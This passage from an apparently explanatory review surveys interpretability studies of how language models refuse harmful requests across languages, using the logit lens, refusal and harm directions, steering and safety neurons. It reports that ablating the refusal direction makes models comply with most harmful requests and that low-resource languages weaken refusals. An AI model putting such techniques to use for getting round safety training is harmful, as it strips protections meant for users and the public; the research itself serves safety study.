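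The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The other six models reached 60.1% to 94.7% in these four languages. Most models studied with the logit lens are about the size of the four smallest, which include Llama-3.1-8B. If the lens shows no safety token on a Lao request, a model of this size may not have identified the request's goal.

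Non-harmful answers are ambiguous for the same reason. An automated audit sorted the small models' non-harmful answers into genuine refusals and failed answers, such as incoherent or generic text. Genuine refusals made up 70.1% of these answers for English requests, 60.8% for Chinese and 23.3% for Lao. Counting all non-harmful answers as refusals would therefore greatly overestimate how often these models refuse in Lao.

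The summaries are an imperfect measure of understanding. In the four lower-resource languages, excluding requests for copyrighted text, the small models still gave harmful answers to 53.7% of the requests whose goal they had failed to recover. In that part of the study, however, they had just fetched an English page that helped with the harmful task, so they could have taken the content of their answers from that page.

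### Whether the model represents the request as harmful

Besides collecting refusal words, Wang and colleagues looked for a direction in hidden-state space that controls refusal. For each language, they averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at a position between the end of the request and the start of the answer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{harmless}]$$

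Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction from all hidden states led three models to comply with around 90% or more of the harmful requests in nearly every language. Removing the English direction had a similar effect. Adding a direction at a single layer made refusals more common. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the English direction reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

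These interventions show that refusals in different languages depend on a similar direction. Wang and colleagues call it a refusal direction, but they calculate it by comparing harmful with harmless requests, and they discarded harmful requests for which refusal tokens had less than half the probability. The direction could therefore represent harm, an upcoming refusal, or both.

Harmful and harmless requests are also harder to tell apart in some languages. To measure this, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each hidden state, $a$ is the average distance to states in its own group, and $b$ is the average distance to states in the other group:

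$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score of 0.5 means the other group is twice as far away as the state's own group, and a score of 0 means both are equally far away. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

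Wang and colleagues consider the weaker separation a key reason models refuse less reliably outside English. But the scores alone don't predict refusals. Llama scores higher in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with most of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% of those in German.

The positions of individual requests' hidden states are better evidence. The hidden states for harmful requests that the models answered lay between those for harmless requests and those for refused ones. When the researchers moved these states towards the refused group, the models refused nearly all of the requests. A model that partly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can therefore still comply if the harm signal is weak.

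### From recognising harm to refusing

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) measured harm and refusal separately in Sarvam-30B, an Indian model for English and the major Indic languages. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Every layer except the first has a mixture of 128 small networks, called experts, instead of a single feed-forward network, and the model selects six of them for each token.

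The researchers calculated a harm direction for each of six languages from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. To see how the hidden state changes when the model refuses, they subtracted the average state for answers that complied from the average for refusals, both taken at the point where the model gives its verdict.

At layer 11, the English harm direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the harm directions of the five Indic languages, which averaged 0.95 with one another. A classifier could identify the prompt's language only 40% of the time at this layer, compared with 99.6% at layer 1 and 96% at layer 18. The model thus represents harm in nearly the same way in all six languages at the layer where information about the language is weakest.

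The change that accompanies a refusal is almost perpendicular to the harm direction. The cosine between the two was at most 0.10 at every layer when the researchers combined the languages, and between 0.04 and 0.15 in each language at layer 11. With a cosine of 0.1, a step along the harm direction moves the state only a tenth as far in the direction of refusal. Most of the change comes in the later layers, as its length grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18.

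The two directions come from different token positions, which may explain part of the angle between them. A model may represent harm differently at the end of a request than when it gives its verdict.

Kompella and Mahajan also estimated how much each component contributes to the refusal token's score. In the last layer, the experts raised the score by 9.5 and attention lowered it by 8.9. Halving that attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only one of 35 harmless requests. The last layer can therefore determine whether the model refuses, and a lens reading from an earlier layer can't include its effect.

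The logit lens showed English safety words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9 when Sarvam-30B responded to Indic requests. These words could be candidates for the next words of an English reasoning text, since Latin letters made up 90–95% of the model's written reasoning. They may therefore not be evidence of hidden English processing.

### A refusal token that rises and disappears

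Another experiment by Kompella and Mahajan shows how an intermediate safety token can become more likely without affecting the output:

1. Run the model on a prompt and add the harm direction to the hidden state after layer 10.
2. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
3. Use the logit lens to read the probability of the refusal token after layers 10, 12, 14 and 18.
4. Compare these readings with those from a run without the addition.

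The paper reports the logarithms of the probabilities. Converted back, they are:

| Layer | Without the addition | With the addition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24% | 1.3% | 5.5 times as likely |
| 12 | 0.0025% | 0.013% | 5.1 times as likely |
| 14 | 2.5 in 100 million | 4.6 in 100 million | 1.9 times as likely |
| 18 (output) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.27 times as likely |

The addition made the refusal token more than five times as likely at layer 10. Kompella and Mahajan write that this effect decays within about two layers, but in their table it is nearly as large at layer 12 and still a factor of 1.9 at layer 14. By the output, the effect has reversed. Even without the addition, the later layers reduce the token's probability from 0.24% to almost zero. Someone who stopped reading at layer 12 would see the refusal token become more likely, although the model is no more likely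 to produce it next.

Steering at layer 15 alone had no effect, and steering several layers at once extended the increase by only one or two layers. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model builds the refusal over many generated tokens rather than converting the harm signal into a refusal in a single pass.

The reasoning text could also explain part of the result. If the researchers read the probabilities at the end of the prompt, the next token is normally the marker that opens the model's reasoning. A refusal word would then be extremely unlikely at that position, even if the model were certain to refuse a few hundred tokens later. Repeating the experiment on a model that answers without reasoning first would show how much of the result this explains.

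When the researchers added the harm direction at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The harm direction can therefore lead to a refusal later even though it has no effect on the next token.

The harm direction also restored refusals less often when it was applied at later layers. In a separate series of tests, it restored them in 93% of cases at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Adding the refused-minus-complied difference worked in at most one of five cases, although this difference corresponds more closely than the harm direction to whether the model refuses.

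This account of generation is based on one reasoning model. Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the study on Qwen3-30B-A3B and again found late components that promote and oppose refusal. They used this model without a reasoning text, so the repeated study can't confirm that refusals build up during reasoning.

### When refusal words appear

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of refusals on English prompts. They trained a classifier to predict from the hidden state at the last prompt token whether the model would refuse if it always chose the most probable token. In all seven models, the classifier ranked a random refused prompt above a random answered one more than 99% of the time. The hidden state therefore contains enough information to predict a refusal before the model generates any output.

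In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the logit lens did not rank "sorry" first until layer 22 or 23 of 28. Howard and colleagues describe the refusal as preceding its wording, which fits the classifier's accuracy, so the layer where "sorry" first ranks highest doesn't show where the refusal is determined. The classifier doesn't show this either, because it may rely on signs of harm that usually lead to a refusal.

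The usual wording of refusals makes "sorry" an even worse guide to timing. Of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals on one set of harmful prompts, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I", so the next token at the end of the prompt is usually "I". The reading for "sorry" presumably comes from a later position, after the model has written "I'm" and begun to refuse.

Safety words also appear at different depths in different models. They appeared about halfway through the layers of Sarvam-30B, and about four fifths of the way through those of Qwen2.5, in a test that used no Chinese prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions that Wang and colleagues found were most similar across languages around layer 12 of 32. We therefore can't use the same layer in every model to judge whether "Sorry" has appeared early or late.

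Even when the last layer favours a refusal, the model may give a different answer. Many programs draw each token at random after dividing all logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, and applying softmax. At $T = 2$, unlikely tokens become more probable. In the English request from *English as Defense Proxy*, for example, "Sorry" was 0.3% as likely as 我, but would be 6% as likely at $T = 2$. The same change can make a compliant word more likely to be drawn instead of a refusal word.

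Howard and colleagues took prompts that the models refused when always choosing the most probable token, and sampled answers to them at temperature $T = 2$. On average, 91.9% of the answers were still refusals. With ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

A model can also refuse without using a known refusal opening. A program that looked for such openings missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5's refusals. Across the seven models, most of the missed refusals began with deflection, pushback or refusal wording that the program did not look for.

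### Weak harm signals in other languages

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) divides failures to refuse into two stages. The model may not represent a request as harmful, or may represent the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal. The paper tests three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages.

Classifiers trained on the hidden states could usually tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even in languages such as Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, where the model refused much less reliably. They ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 85% of the time. In Yoruba and Zulu, their accuracy approached chance in the late layers. A harmful answer to a Hindi request is therefore more likely to come from a weak signal, while in Yoruba the model may have failed to represent the harm.

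In this account, the model refuses when the hidden state is far enough along the refusal direction. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the harm signal has a length of 5. If its cosine with the refusal direction is 0.8, it contributes 4 and triggers a refusal. If the cosine is 0.4, it contributes only 2 and the model doesn't refuse, although a classifier might still detect the harm easily. A shorter signal in the right direction could also fall below the threshold.

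Ifebi and colleagues found no case where a strong enough harm signal failed to produce a refusal signal, while Kompella and Mahajan locate the problem after the model has detected harm. Both results fit a harm signal that is present but too weak, although they seem to contradict each other. In Sarvam-30B, the harm direction for the Indic languages was only about three fifths to two thirds as long as the English one, and strengthening it restored refusals.

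The studies' results differ more clearly on how similar this signal is across languages. The cosine of 0.90 in Sarvam-30B corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. Ifebi and colleagues measured angles from English of 40 to 65 degrees even for high-resource languages, and almost 90 degrees for the languages with the least text. But they compared classifier weights, while Kompella and Mahajan compared average differences. Many different sets of weights can separate a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions, so the weights may differ even when the average differences agree. Sarvam's focus on Indic languages could also explain some of the gap.

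Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, combined direction and strength in one measure. They calculated the difference between harmful and harmless requests for English, $r_{\mathrm{en}}$, and for another language, $r_\ell$. The retained component is

$$R = \frac{r_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot r_{\mathrm{en}}} = \cos(r_{\mathrm{en}}, r_\ell) \, \frac{|r_\ell|}{|r_{\mathrm{en}}|}$$

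For literal translations into Swahili, Llama's Swahili difference at layer 16 had a cosine of 0.46 with the English difference and retained 27% of the English signal, so it was about 59% as long. Nearly all other model-language pairs tested (with Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili) retained less than 10%, and some values were negative.

Oppong and colleagues measured similarity but did not intervene on the models, so a low similarity doesn't prove that the English direction has no effect in a language. When Wang and colleagues removed the English direction from Gemma, its compliance with harmful Yoruba requests rose from 57% to 87%, so the direction had been contributing to refusals in Yoruba even though they were unreliable.

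The models' lack of understanding also makes the results harder to interpret. Native speakers found many answers that repeated the prompt, switched languages or contained broken Amharic script. But Mistral evidently understood at least one harmful request, because it complied with a coherent answer in Swahili.

### Shared and language-specific safety mechanisms

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (*Who Transfers Safety?*, 2026) identified parts of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B that support refusals in several languages. Their "safety neurons" are single rows or columns of the attention matrices. A row or column qualifies if switching it off changes the model's output especially strongly on jailbreak prompts but not on ordinary ones. Shared safety neurons meet this test in both English and another language.

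Switching off the shared neurons raised the rate of harmful answers in six other languages, including Chinese, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Switching off random neurons raised it by at most 1.4 points. This is causal evidence that refusals in other languages depend partly on neurons that also support refusals in English.

However, switching off all of a language's safety neurons had a much larger effect, increasing harmful answers by an average of 26 to 37 points, although that average includes English. Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable, but judging by their numbers, the shared neurons seem to account for only part of the models' safety behaviour.

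In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found a stronger connection between safety and language. They used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden states of three models into features, then compared the directions of features that predict harmful answers with those of features that identify the prompt's language. In the late layers, the average cosine between the two was 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only around 0.1 in Gemma-2-9B.

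This overlap affected the models' answers. When the researchers switched off five harm features on Hindi prompts, all three models gave fewer harmful answers. Llama and Qwen also wrote much less in Hindi, while Gemma still wrote mostly in Hindi. In another test, the researchers replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones and switched off features linked to harmless Vietnamese answers. The share of Vietnamese lines fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, where the two languages' harm features were very similar, but by less than one point in Llama, where they were not.

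The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues, like Kompella and Mahajan, compare harmful with harmless requests to look for a shared direction. Upadhyaya and Sikdar look for features that predict whether an answer will be harmful or harmless. A model could recognise harm in much the same way across languages but use different mechanisms to write its answer in each one.

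The results from different layers fit this explanation. Languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, but the features in the late layers best predicted whether the answer would be safe. In Sarvam-30B, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indic language at layer 11, but at most two were at layer 18. The explanation works less well for the African languages that Oppong and colleagues tested, where even the difference between harmful and harmless requests bore little resemblance to the one in English.

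English safety features were the least similar to those of other languages in the late layers of all three models that Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied. An English "Sorry" in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism for refusing in Chinese is active. But the researchers analysed only the five strongest features per language and layer, so they could have missed features that English shares with Chinese.

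### Reading the token together with the answer

Checking the model's final answer rules out some explanations for a safety token at an intermediate layer, but usually leaves several others. The table assumes that human reviewers have judged the request harmful.

| Safety token in the middle layers | Answer | Explanations that remain | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | refusal | The token helps to produce the refusal, or it is a by-product of recognising harm, or the model favours English words in general. | Remove the token's direction and count refusals. Repeat the reading on matched harmless requests. |
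| present | harmful | The harm signal is too weak, or later components oppose the refusal, or the token only reflects the topic. | Strengthen the harm direction at every generated token. Measure what the late layers add. Compare with harmless requests on the same topic. |
| absent | refusal | The model refuses in other words, or the wording appears only in later layers, or the refusal develops during reasoning. | Build the word list from the model's own refusals. Read later layers and later token positions. |
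| absent | harmful | The model did not understand the request, or did not represent the harm, or represents it in a form the lens does not show. | Ask for a summary of the goal in English. Train a classifier on harmful and harmless requests. |
| absent | unusable | The model did not understand the request, or cannot write well in the target language. | Ask for the summary, then ask for an answer to a harmless request in the target language. |

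The first row is the hardest to resolve, because the token and the refusal appear together. We could take Chinese requests that a model refuses and remove the hidden state's component along the unembedding row for "Sorry" at every layer where the token ranks high. If the model still refuses just as often in Chinese, the English token is probably a by-product.

If refusals become rarer, the result is still ambiguous, because the rows for "Sorry" and 抱歉 may overlap, as those for "big" and 大 probably do. A second run could remove only the part of the English row perpendicular to the Chinese one, and a third could remove a random direction of the same size. If the second run reduced refusals clearly more than the third, the English token would have its own effect on refusals.
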